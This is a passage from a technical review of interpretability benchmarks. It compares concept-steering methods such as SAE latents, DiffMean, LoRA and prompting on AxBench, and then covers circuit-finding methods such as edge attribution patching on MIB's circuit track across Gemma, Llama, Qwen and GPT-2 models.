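$A$ and $B$ are thin matrices, so with a rank of 4, correcting a 2,304 by 2,304 matrix takes 18,432 numbers instead of about 5.3 million. LoReFT, a related method, learns a low-rank edit to the activations instead of the weights.

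Three methods steer with a single direction at one layer. Difference-in-means (DiffMean) subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it:

$$w = \operatorname*{mean}_{h \in H^{+}} h \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{h \in H^{-}} h$$

It needs no training beyond computing the averages. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, learns one direction for both detection and steering. The activation $h_i$ at token $i$ gets a detection score $a_i$, and during training the method adds the direction in proportion to the average of the $k$ highest scores:

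$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w), \qquad h_i' = h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathrm{TopK}} a_j\Big)\, w$$

Training ReFT-r1 makes answers that contain the concept more likely and penalizes detection scores outside the top $k$. Unlike DiffMean, which uses only the activations that texts produce, ReFT-r1 also learns from how its edit changes the model's output.

SAE steering uses the decoder direction $v_f$ of the latent that supplied the concept, scaled by a typical high activation $m_f$ of that latent:

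$$h' = h + \alpha\, m_f\, v_f$$

A variant called SAE-A uses the labeled training examples to choose the latent whose activation best distinguishes texts with the concept from texts without it.

### Scoring a steered answer

A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept ($C$), follows the instruction ($I$) and reads fluently ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

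$$S = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{C} + \dfrac{1}{I} + \dfrac{1}{F}}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give examples of a nonzero score and a zero score from Gemma-2-9B. They steered the model toward alcohol and asked for "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. The judge gave 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score was 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. When they steered with a latent for China, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The concept rating was 2 but the instruction rating was 0, so the answer scored 0.

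Each of the three ratings is 0, 1 or 2, and an answer with no 0 scores 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2 overall. An average of 0.16 over many answers means that between 8 and 16 percent of them had no 0 on any rating. AxBench averages mostly reflect the share of such answers, so a low average doesn't mean that every answer was slightly off.

### Results at the four sites

For detection, the score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

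| Detection | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 |
| Asking a language model | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| SAE-A | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 |
| Word counts | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 |
| SAE | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 |

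ReFT-r1 ranks first at three sites and sixth at the last. The drop occurs within Gemma-2-9B, between two sites that differ in both layer and list of concepts.

A classifier that only counts words also does about as well as SAE-A. As with the probes on untrained models, high accuracy here is weak evidence that a method has found a concept the model uses.

Steering separates the methods far more.

| Steering (0 to 2) | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
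|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full finetuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |

The methods rank in almost the same order at all four sites across the two sizes of Gemma 2, but LoReFT scores 0.003 higher than prompting at one site, ReFT-r1 scores 0.028 higher than LoRA at another, and SAE-A scores 0.003 higher than the plain SAE at a third. Both SAE methods score below DiffMean at all four sites.

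The gaps between methods vary more across models than their ranking does. Prompting leads LoRA by 0.06 and 0.09 on the 2B model but by 0.47 and 0.49 on the 9B model, because prompting improves with size and LoRA gets slightly worse. Wu and colleagues conclude that steering through a model's internal representations is still far behind prompting and finetuning. This describes the 9B results well, but on the 2B model LoReFT and prompting are practically tied.

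Layer depth matters more than model size for the methods that use one direction at one layer. DiffMean leads the SAE by 0.12 and 0.13 at the two middle layers, but only by 0.03 and 0.02 at the two late ones. ReFT-r1 also scores lower at the late layers than at the middle layers in both models.

Some of the differences between sites come from the concepts. Prompting and full finetuning do not involve a chosen layer, yet on the 2B model they score 0.03 and 0.08 higher with the layer 20 list than with the layer 10 list, which only the concepts and random variation can explain. All methods at a site share one list, so differences between lists affect only comparisons between sites.

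### Two ways the SAE suite affects the result

Drawing the concepts from Gemma Scope should favor SAEs over DiffMean, LoRA and prompting, because every concept on the list has a latent that supposedly represents it. A concept chosen independently might not have one.

However, a wrong label could greatly lower an SAE's score without affecting the other methods. Suppose the latent described as "terms related to apple trees" really responds to plant diseases. GPT-4o-mini then writes training examples about apple trees, LoRA, ReFT-r1 and DiffMean learn that concept from them, and the prompt also asks for apple trees. The SAE latent still steers toward plant diseases, so the judge gives it a 0 for the concept. Wu and colleagues caution that their SAE results depend on the automatic labels.

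The average steering score can't show how often this happens. An SAE score of 0.17 could mean that a sixth of the latents reliably score 1 and the rest have useless labels, or that every latent works about one time in six. The first case would call for better labels, while the second would be a problem with the latents themselves.

SAE-A offers a partial check, because it replaces a badly labeled latent with one that demonstrably responds to the concept. Average detection rises from 0.695 to 0.917, so the original labels often did not point to the best latent. But average steering falls slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157, despite the better match between concept and latent. As in RAVEL's test on Llama2-7B, the latents that best detected a concept did not necessarily control the model's output.

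Another mismatch at the 2B sites is that the SAEs were trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B, while the benchmark steers the instruction-tuned version. This applies only to the two SAE rows and has no obvious effect on the scores, since SAE steering is about as weak on the 9B model.

### Different concepts and better-chosen latents

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench did not give SAEs a fair test. They label latents with human-tagged data instead of descriptions written by a language model, and on Gemma-2-9B they raise SAE steering close to LoRA, though still below prompting.

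Their data are posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, where users attach tags such as "baseball" to their questions. For each latent, they measure the share of a post's tokens on which it is active and predict the tag whenever that share exceeds a threshold. They then score how well the latent's predictions match the real tags:

$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + c\,FP + FN}, \qquad c = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

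$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses. $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a setting that the researchers fix at 0.001. For a tag on 1 percent of posts, $c$ is about 10, so a false alarm counts ten times as much as a miss, which favors latents that stay off when the topic is absent. If 100 of 10,000 posts are tagged "baseball", a latent that finds 80 of them but also flags 20 other posts scores 0.42, compared with 0.80 if false alarms and misses had equal weight.

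The researchers discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with a low output score, an earlier measure of how strongly a latent affects what the model writes. They keep the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They also change the test in other ways.

| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Automatic descriptions of latents | Tags chosen by forum users |
| Latent for each concept | The one the description came from | The best match among the tagged posts |
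| Which concepts enter the test | 500 latents per site | The 50 pairs that match best |
| Layers of Gemma-2-9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| SAEs | Those with published descriptions | Very sparse ones, with an L0 of about 10 |
| Edit | Adds the latent's direction | Clamps the latent to a fixed value |
| Instructions per concept | 10 (5 to choose the strength, 5 to test) | 20, with repeated cross-validation |
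| LoRA score | Measured on the same concepts | Taken from AxBench |

They choose the steering strength separately for each latent, from 20 values. Wu and colleagues had also chosen it separately for each concept in AxBench, but the newer paper describes AxBench as using one strength for all latents and presents the separate choice as a change. The two teams differ in how carefully they chose the strength.

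Clamping is unlikely to explain the improvement either. Because the decoder is linear and the researchers add back the SAE's reconstruction error, setting latent $f$ from its current value $z_f$ to $\alpha$ gives

$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_f)\, v_f$$

Clamping a latent that is off is the same as adding $\alpha v_f$. When Wu and colleagues tried clamping, it scored lower than addition.

Jørgensen and Hansen also ran a control with 100 random latents and their original labels, and the results were largely consistent with AxBench's. Using more instructions and searching more widely for the right strength therefore did not much improve the SAEs' results without the new selection.

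Part of the gain comes from choosing better latents, since the selected latents steered better than random ones even when both kept their old automatic labels. The output score and sparsity each contributed only modestly. Selecting by interpretability alone therefore helped in this experiment, although SAE-A's similar selection had not helped in AxBench. The most likely reason is that SAE-A needed a latent for every concept on a fixed list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could drop any tag without a good match.

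The new concepts also seem easier. Prompting improved with the new tags too, possibly because a tag like "baseball" is easier for the model to use than a long automatic description. This weakens the comparison with LoRA, whose score comes from the old concepts and might also have improved with the tags. Prompting is the only competing method tested on the new concepts, and it remained ahead.

SAEs nearly caught up with prompting on the concept rating, and the remaining gap is mostly in fluency and following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering through latents as controlled damage to the model, which is poorly suited to production use but can still show that a latent has the effect its label describes.

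The judge may also miss some successes. With a latent for Spain, the model wrote a Spanish comment in a piece of code, and the judge gave it a concept rating of 0. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher ratings than GPT-4o-mini, but the researchers found no clear sign that the judge favored one method over another.

AxBench's low SAE score measured the whole procedure of training SAEs on Gemma 2, labeling their latents automatically, and steering with the latent each label came from. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labeling and the list of concepts and got a much better score from the same suite of SAEs. They tested only concepts for which a good latent exists, so their result does not show that SAEs match LoRA on an arbitrary concept.

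Jørgensen and Hansen also tried their procedure on Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope, but they could not steer it well and do not explain why. Llama Scope's latents may be less suitable, Llama itself may be harder to steer this way, or the settings, which they had tuned on Gemma, may not suit Llama. If they used the same steering strengths, edits that suited Gemma's activations could have been too strong for Llama's. The improvement has therefore been shown only on Gemma-2-9B, and the original low score also came from a single model family.

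### Newer steering methods

SAEs have dropped out of most later competition on AxBench, which is now between trained steering methods and prompting. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, introduced a training objective called RePS that can be applied to a single direction, LoRA or LoReFT. For each instruction $x$, it uses an answer with the concept, $y^c$, and an ordinary answer, $y$. Training raises the difference between their log-probabilities in the steered model:

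$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta}{|y^c|}\log p_{\mathrm{steered}}(y^c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_{\mathrm{steered}}(y \mid x)$$

Dividing by the lengths $|y^c|$ and $|y|$ keeps long answers from dominating. The weight $\beta$ grows when the unsteered model assigns especially low probability to the answer with the concept. A second term trains the same direction to suppress the concept, by removing the direction from the activations and rewarding the ordinary answer.

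Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, instead imitate prompting. They compare a model's activations with and without a steering prompt and find that the prompt changes some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. The usual steering vector changes every token equally. Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), learns how strongly to steer each token from its activation:

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w + b)\, z$$

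$z$ is the steering direction, and $w$ and $b$ determine the strength at token $i$. Heyman and Vandeputte train PSR and ordinary constant steering with two objectives, making the desired answer more likely and bringing the steered activations close to those of the prompted model. They report results for AxBench's layer 20 lists on both Gemma 2 models. The table also includes HyperSteer, a network that generates the edit from a description of the concept.

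| Methods that can edit several layers | 2B, layer 20 list | 9B, layer 20 list |
|---|---|---|
| PSR, imitating activations | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| LoReFT with RePS | 0.805 | 0.757 |
| LoRA with RePS | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Constant, predicting answers | 0.792 | 0.757 |
| Constant, imitating activations | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| PSR, predicting answers | 0.690 | 0.827 |
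| LoRA, original objective | 0.641 | 0.602 |

Heyman and Vandeputte claim that the version of PSR that imitates activations at every layer has the best scores so far on both lists. Its answers include the concept more reliably than prompted answers do, but on the 2B model they are noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

Below first place, the order changes a lot between the two models. Of the 36 pairs these nine methods form, 20 keep their order, 15 reverse and one ties on the 9B model. About 18 would keep their order if the two rankings were unrelated. Six methods beat prompting on the 2B model, but only two do on the 9B model. LoRA with RePS goes from 0.06 ahead of prompting to 0.44 behind.

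AxBench's original ranking was much steadier because the methods' scores were so far apart. An SAE that scores below 0.2 will do worse than prompting under almost any conditions. Among methods that all score between 0.6 and 0.9 on the 2B model, an improvement that depends on the model can easily change the order. Testing on a second model therefore matters more for ranking strong methods than for comparing SAEs with prompting.

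Random variation is probably too small to explain the reversals. Constant steering at one layer, trained to predict answers, closely resembles ReFT-r1, so testing it nearly repeats the ReFT-r1 measurement. Heyman and Vandeputte obtained scores of 0.504 and 0.633 for it, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.509 and 0.630 in AxBench. The change of concepts could contribute more, but on the 2B model it changed the scores for prompting and finetuning by less than 0.1.

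The clearest reversal is between the two training objectives. These scores are for edits at layer 20 only.

| Edit at one layer | Objective | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Predicting answers | 0.504 | 0.633 |
| Constant | Imitating activations | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| PSR | Predicting answers | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| PSR | Imitating activations | 0.367 | 0.900 |

Imitation is worse by 0.19 and 0.25 on the 2B model but better by 0.27 and 0.23 on the 9B model. A developer who tested only the 2B model would have discarded the objective that works best on the 9B model. One plausible reason for the reversal is that Gemma-2-9B responds better to prompts, so its prompted activations are a better target to copy. Layer depth could also matter, because an edit at layer 20 leaves only the last few layers of the 2B model to act on it. But imitation also does better on the 9B model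 when the methods edit every layer, so depth is unlikely to be the whole cause.

Heyman and Vandeputte also test PSR on Llama, Qwen, Phi-3 and Mistral models, but with other tasks. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) similarly uses 18 models for its main experiments but reports AxBench scores only for Gemma-2-2B. Its shift adapter, which adds one learned vector per layer to every token, scores 0.87. A form of difference-in-means scores 0.21, which is between the scores AxBench reported for DiffMean at the two layers it tested in that model (0.297 and 0.178).

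### Gemma 3 and Qwen

In their RePS paper, Wu and colleagues extend AxBench to Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B. To save computing time, they use 100 concepts from the list for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. RePS steers better than the usual language-modeling objective across the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, but it still trails prompting, though by a smaller gap. The two objectives are about equally good at suppressing concepts on the Gemma 2 models, which are the benchmark's standard ones, but RePS does better on Gemma 3.

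These runs can't show whether SAEs would do better on Gemma 3, because Google had not yet released Gemma Scope 2. But they test the Gemma 3 models on concepts from another model's latents, which removes one link between the concepts and the model under test.

Wang and colleagues, who report steering scores for Qwen-2.5-3B as well as Gemma 2, tie the concepts even more closely to the SAEs than AxBench does. They test each SAE on 100 concepts drawn from its own latents. Two SAEs on the same model are therefore tested on different concepts, and one may score higher because its latents have easier descriptions.

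They also find that the choice of latent matters on all three models. They amplify each latent, measure how much the probabilities of the most likely next tokens change, and favor the latents with the largest effect. Averaged over the three models, this improves steering scores by 52.5 percent compared with choosing latents by output score. Some of the gain may come from trying several groups of latents and keeping the best group for each SAE. Still, the result supports Jørgensen and Hansen's view that the latents AxBench used understate what SAEs can do, and extends that view to a model outside the Gemma family.

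The Gemma 3 experiment tests trained steering methods and prompting but no SAEs, while Wang and colleagues' selection experiment on Qwen compares SAEs only with one another. Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope now provide the missing SAEs. Using forum tags as a fixed list of concepts for both Gemma 3 and a Qwen3 model would stop the SAE suite from determining which concepts are tested. Researchers would also have to keep the tags that lack a well-matched latent, and run LoRA and DiffMean on the same list.

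## MIB's circuit track: the same methods on four language models

Most of the comparisons so far changed something besides the subject model, such as the SAE suite or the list of concepts. Fewer things changed in MIB's circuit track, where Mueller and colleagues ran ten variants of circuit-finding methods on up to four models from four developers, with the same prompts and scoring rule. None of the methods needs an SAE. The best methods are mostly the same on every model, but two methods that match or beat them on one model score far below them on another.

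### Scoring circuits of ten sizes

Each method scores the importance of every edge or node in the model. Mueller and colleagues build circuits from the most important edges or nodes and test each circuit by patching everything outside it with counterfactual values.

The task they use on all four models is indirect object identification (IOI), the test with sentences about who receives something. In one prompt, Nick and John visit a car dealership, and the text breaks off after "Nick offered a nail to". The answer is John. In the counterfactual version Bob offers the nail, so nothing favors John over Nick. The measure $m$ is the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for the two possible answers. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

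$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit, in which every component has its counterfactual value. If the full model favors John by 5 logits, the empty circuit by 1 and the circuit by 4, faithfulness is 3 / 4 = 0.75.

A larger circuit usually scores higher, so comparing two methods at a single size could favor whichever happens to do well there. Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's edges to all of them, and compute two areas:

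$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $k$ is the share of edges in the circuit. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

CPR and CMD score a circuit differently when it leaves out components that work against the right answer. Such a circuit may favor John more strongly than the full model does. If its faithfulness is 1.5, the extra 0.5 raises its CPR score but counts as an error under CMD. CPR therefore suits someone looking for the components that help with a task, and CMD suits someone who wants to reproduce what the model does, including its mistakes. Mueller and colleagues build separate circuits for each metric, using the edges with the highest scores for CPR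 and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports CMD only in its appendix, because a method that correctly finds strong negative components will put them into its circuits early, which lowers faithfulness and raises CMD. How much this matters depends on the weight of each circuit size. The researchers connect the ten points with straight lines, so the weight of a size is half the distance between its neighbors. For the sizes MIB uses, that gives:

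| Share of edges | 0.1 to 5% (six sizes) | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in CPR and CMD | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The full model always has a faithfulness of 1, so a method whose circuits recovered nothing until every edge was included would get a CMD of 0.75. Circuits of randomly chosen edges score between 0.68 and 0.75 in MIB, which fits this calculation. The circuits with a fifth and half of the edges together account for 80 percent of the weight that a method can influence. The objection about negative components therefore matters mainly if the imbalance persists in circuits that large.

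The weights also mean that CMD depends little on how well a method does on small circuits, which are the ones a person could hope to read. A method could fail completely at every size up to 1 percent of the edges, reproduce the model perfectly at every larger size, and still score 0.014. The paper's illustration of the two areas uses a logarithmic axis, so small circuits take up much more room there than in the score.

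### How the methods score edges

The most direct method is exact edge patching. To score the edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the researcher runs the model on the original prompt but passes $v$ the output that $u$ produced on the counterfactual prompt. The resulting change in $m$ is the edge's score. This takes a separate run for every edge, and even GPT-2 Small has tens of thousands of edges, so Mueller and colleagues found it impractical on their larger models.

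Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects together from a gradient:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{u \to v} = (a_u - a_u') \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

Here $a_u$ and $a_u'$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and counterfactual prompts, and the derivative measures how sensitive $m$ is to small changes in $v$'s input. Scoring all the edges together takes only one run on each prompt and one backward pass.

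The estimate can be badly wrong when $m$ is not linear in $a_u$. Suppose $a_u$ is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, and $m$ rises from 0 to 2 as $a_u$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The true effect of the edge is 2, but EAP scores it as 0 because the slope at $a_u = 3$ is zero.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope over several points between the two values. With five points at 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7, the slopes are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.8, so the estimated effect is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, much closer to the true effect. MIB includes two versions, both with five steps. EAP-IG-inputs gradually moves the input token vectors from one prompt to the other. EAP-IG-activations does the same with the activations inside the model, one layer at a time, so it needs roughly five passes per layer instead of five in total. On Llama-3.1-8B, which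 has 32 layers, that is roughly 160 passes.

The same estimates work for nodes as well as edges. To compare the two kinds of circuit, Mueller and colleagues count each node as all of its outgoing edges. If a circuit includes only part of a component's output vector, the edge count shrinks in proportion, so 192 of 768 numbers from a component with 100 outgoing edges count as 25 edges.

Information flow routes (IFR) uses no counterfactual input. It includes an edge if the output of one component closely resembles the input of the other, on the assumption that the first has written something the second reads. The remaining method, uniform gradient sampling (UGS), learns a mask over all the edges. Training keeps the masked model's predictions close to the original ones and penalizes the number of edges kept. UGS therefore evaluates many edges together, whereas patching tests one at a time. This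 could matter when two components can compensate for each other, because removing only one changes nothing and both appear unimportant. UGS needs too much memory for Gemma and Llama, so it has scores only on the two smaller models.

Mueller and colleagues also vary what replaces a removed edge while a method computes its scores. Besides the counterfactual value, they try the average activation and a vector learned to do as little damage as possible. All the final tests use counterfactual values.

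### Which models can do which tasks

Mueller and colleagues chose models that differ in size, developer, ability and how much researchers had already studied them. They warn that the heavily studied GPT-2 Small may work in qualitatively different ways from larger models. Qwen-2.5-0.5B performs well for its size and had been studied little. Each model's accuracy limits which tasks it can be used for. The proceedings version of the paper gives these accuracies, in percent, for answers the models wrote freely.

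| Model | IOI | Simple multiple choice (MCQA) | Addition | Subtraction | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71 | 92 | 96 | 88 | 93 | 79 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 83 | 100 | 65 | 43 | 79 | 59 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 99 | 100 | 37 | 29 | 73 | 58 |
| GPT-2 Small | 92 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 3 |

A few of these accuracies differ slightly from those in the first section, such as 37 percent instead of 30 for Qwen on addition. ARC Challenge is the harder third of ARC's school science questions.

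Llama's low score on IOI reflects how it generates text. All four models choose correctly every time when only the probabilities of the two names are compared. This comparison is also closer to what the circuit track measures, since $m$ compares two candidate answers. GPT-2 Small does not benefit in the same way on multiple choice. When restricted to the four options, it gets 30 percent on MCQA and 23 percent on ARC, while guessing would give 25 percent.

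*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a later paper about a competition on MIB, describes the rule as at least 75 percent accuracy. Llama's 71 percent on IOI falls short if the model answers freely, but every model that MIB includes on IOI or a multiple-choice task meets the rule when accuracy is measured among the given options. Gemma and Qwen are left out of arithmetic because of how they split numbers, but they would have failed the accuracy rule there anyway.

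That leaves 11 combinations of model and task. Llama appears in five of them, Gemma in three, Qwen in two and GPT-2 Small in one. IOI is the only task tested on all four models, and one of the easiest. Most of the evidence on the harder tasks comes from Llama.

### Rankings on the four models

These are the CMD scores on IOI, arithmetic and ARC. The simple multiple-choice results come later, in the calculation of how much the model contributes to a score. "Counterfactual", "average" and "learned" refer to the replacement values each method used.

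| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | IOI, Gemma | IOI, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama | ARC Easy, Gemma | ARC Easy, Llama | ARC Challenge, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP, average | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
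| EAP, learned | 0.30 | 0.16 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Node patching, gradient | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Node patching, integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IFR | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
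| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

In all 11 combinations, EAP and its two integrated-gradient versions beat both kinds of node patching when they use counterfactual values, and EAP does better with counterfactual values than with averages. The test's design partly explains both results. A node counts as all its outgoing edges, so node circuits can't be as sparse, and the test itself uses counterfactual replacements. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge both advantages. Like DAS's lead in the causal-variable track, these results should carry over to most models.

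However, the size of the second advantage varies a lot between models. On IOI, counterfactual values improve EAP's score by 0.26 on GPT-2 Small, 0.19 on Gemma and only 0.03 on Qwen and Llama. Testing only one of these models could therefore give a misleading idea of how much the choice of replacement value matters.

How much integrated gradients help also depends on the model. On IOI, EAP-IG-inputs beats plain EAP by 0.13 on Qwen and 0.02 on Gemma, and ties with it on GPT-2 and Llama. The tie on Llama is partly a limit of the metric, since a score of 0.01 leaves almost no room for improvement.

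Exact edge patching changes rank the most between models. On GPT-2 Small it has the best score on IOI, 0.02, though four other methods score 0.03. On Qwen it scores 0.49, worse than every other method except IFR. One possible explanation, according to Mueller and colleagues, is that they used fewer examples for exact patching because it takes so long. They also point out that it measures each edge separately and can miss the effect of removing several together.

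I find the first explanation more convincing for Qwen. Plain EAP also treats edges separately and only approximates what exact patching measures, yet it scored 0.15. An approximation is unlikely to do that much better than exact patching unless the exact version had worse data. Rerunning EAP on the same reduced set of examples would settle this and take little compute. If EAP's score also got much worse, the drop on Qwen would have little to do with the model.

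The other large change is in EAP-IG-activations. On ARC Easy it ties for first on Gemma with 0.04, but on Llama it scores 0.30 against 0.11 for plain EAP and EAP-IG-inputs. As far as the paper indicates, this change is not due to fewer examples. In the CPR scores that Arad and colleagues list for the same questions, EAP-IG-activations leads EAP-IG-inputs on Gemma by 1.70 to 1.53 but trails it on Llama by 0.71 to 1.04. EAP-IG-activations is also weak on ARC Challenge in Llama, so the problem probably isn't specific to one set of questions. Node circuits in Llama also score almost as badly as random ones on both sets, although in Gemma they do reasonably well on ARC Easy. Mueller and colleagues do not explain why several methods fail on ARC in Llama.

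The overall ranking depends on these two Llama results. Averaged over all 11 combinations, EAP-IG-inputs has a CMD of 0.068, plain EAP 0.075 and EAP-IG-activations 0.095. Without the two Llama ARC scores, EAP-IG-activations would come first at 0.041, ahead of EAP-IG-inputs at 0.047. Mueller and colleagues recommend EAP-IG-inputs as the best on average and call the others competitive. It also takes much less compute than EAP-IG-activations, so the recommendation would probably be the same without the two Llama scores.

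IFR does worse than random circuits on IOI in Gemma and Llama and on ARC Challenge, although the published paper describes it as significantly better than random. Its score of 0.83 on IOI in Llama is worse than the 0.75 for recovering nothing, so some circuits must favor the wrong name or overshoot the full model's preference by more than 100 percent. But on arithmetic in Llama, IFR scores 0.22, better than plain node patching, so its failures depend on the task as well as the model.

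Later work does not always repeat the full set of models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP, which replaces integrated gradients with a modified gradient calculation, for both nodes and edges. It reports averages over three runs with different random seeds, but only on Llama 3.1, and takes the other methods' scores from Mueller and colleagues. On ARC, Llama 3.1 is the one model where EAP-IG-activations is known to do badly, so any lead RelP has over it there might not appear on Gemma.

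### A fifth model with a known circuit

CMD measures whether a circuit behaves like the model, not whether it contains the edges the model uses. Nobody knows which edges an ordinary language model uses, so Mueller and colleagues trained a fifth model to perform IOI with a circuit they had specified in advance.

They follow the pattern of *InterpBench* (Gupta and colleagues, 2024), a collection of transformers with built-in circuits. Training aligns each network's internal steps with an algorithm the researchers wrote. It also stops components outside the circuit from affecting the output, since otherwise the network could match the algorithm and still compute part of its output outside the circuit.

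When the circuit is known, the score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge in the circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it. Guessing should give 0.5.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, average | 0.78 |
| EAP, learned | 0.77 |
| UGS | 0.74 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.73 |
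| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
| IFR | 0.71 |
| Node patching, integrated gradients | 0.62 |
| Random circuits | 0.44 |
| Node patching, gradient | 0.30 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

This ranking is quite different from the one on real models. EAP-IG-inputs, the best method overall on CMD, ties with IFR, which was often no better than random. Average replacement values also do slightly better than counterfactual ones, though counterfactual values did better in all 11 combinations.

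A gap of 0.05 may well be noise, because the test covers one artificial model on one task, and random scores gave 0.44 when they should give about 0.5. The artificial circuit may also be easier to find than a real one because training suppressed everything outside it. Still, the only test with a known correct answer does not support choosing EAP-IG-inputs over EAP-IG-activations, or the view that using counterfactual values finds more accurate circuits rather than circuits that pass a counterfactual test.

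A shortage of examples does not easily explain the score of 0.28 for exact edge patching. Extra noise should move an AUROC toward 0.5, but at 0.28 the method tends to rank true edges below false ones. The counterfactual inputs, or the way signed effects were converted into a ranking, may have lowered the score. Plain node patching has nearly the same problem. If the cause also affects ordinary models, it could contribute to the bad result on Qwen.

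### The BlackboxNLP shared task

In 2025 BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the inner workings of language models, invited researchers to submit new methods to MIB. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, according to Arad and colleagues. The track used the same four models. Participants uploaded either importance scores or nine finished circuits for each combination of model and task (the tenth size is the whole model), and the organizers scored them on private test sets.

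In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues combined existing methods in three ways. The parallel version averages the scores of plain EAP and its two integrated-gradient variants. The sequential version uses EAP-IG-inputs as the starting point for a learned mask. The hybrid version averages the sequential version's scores with those of the three methods in the parallel version.

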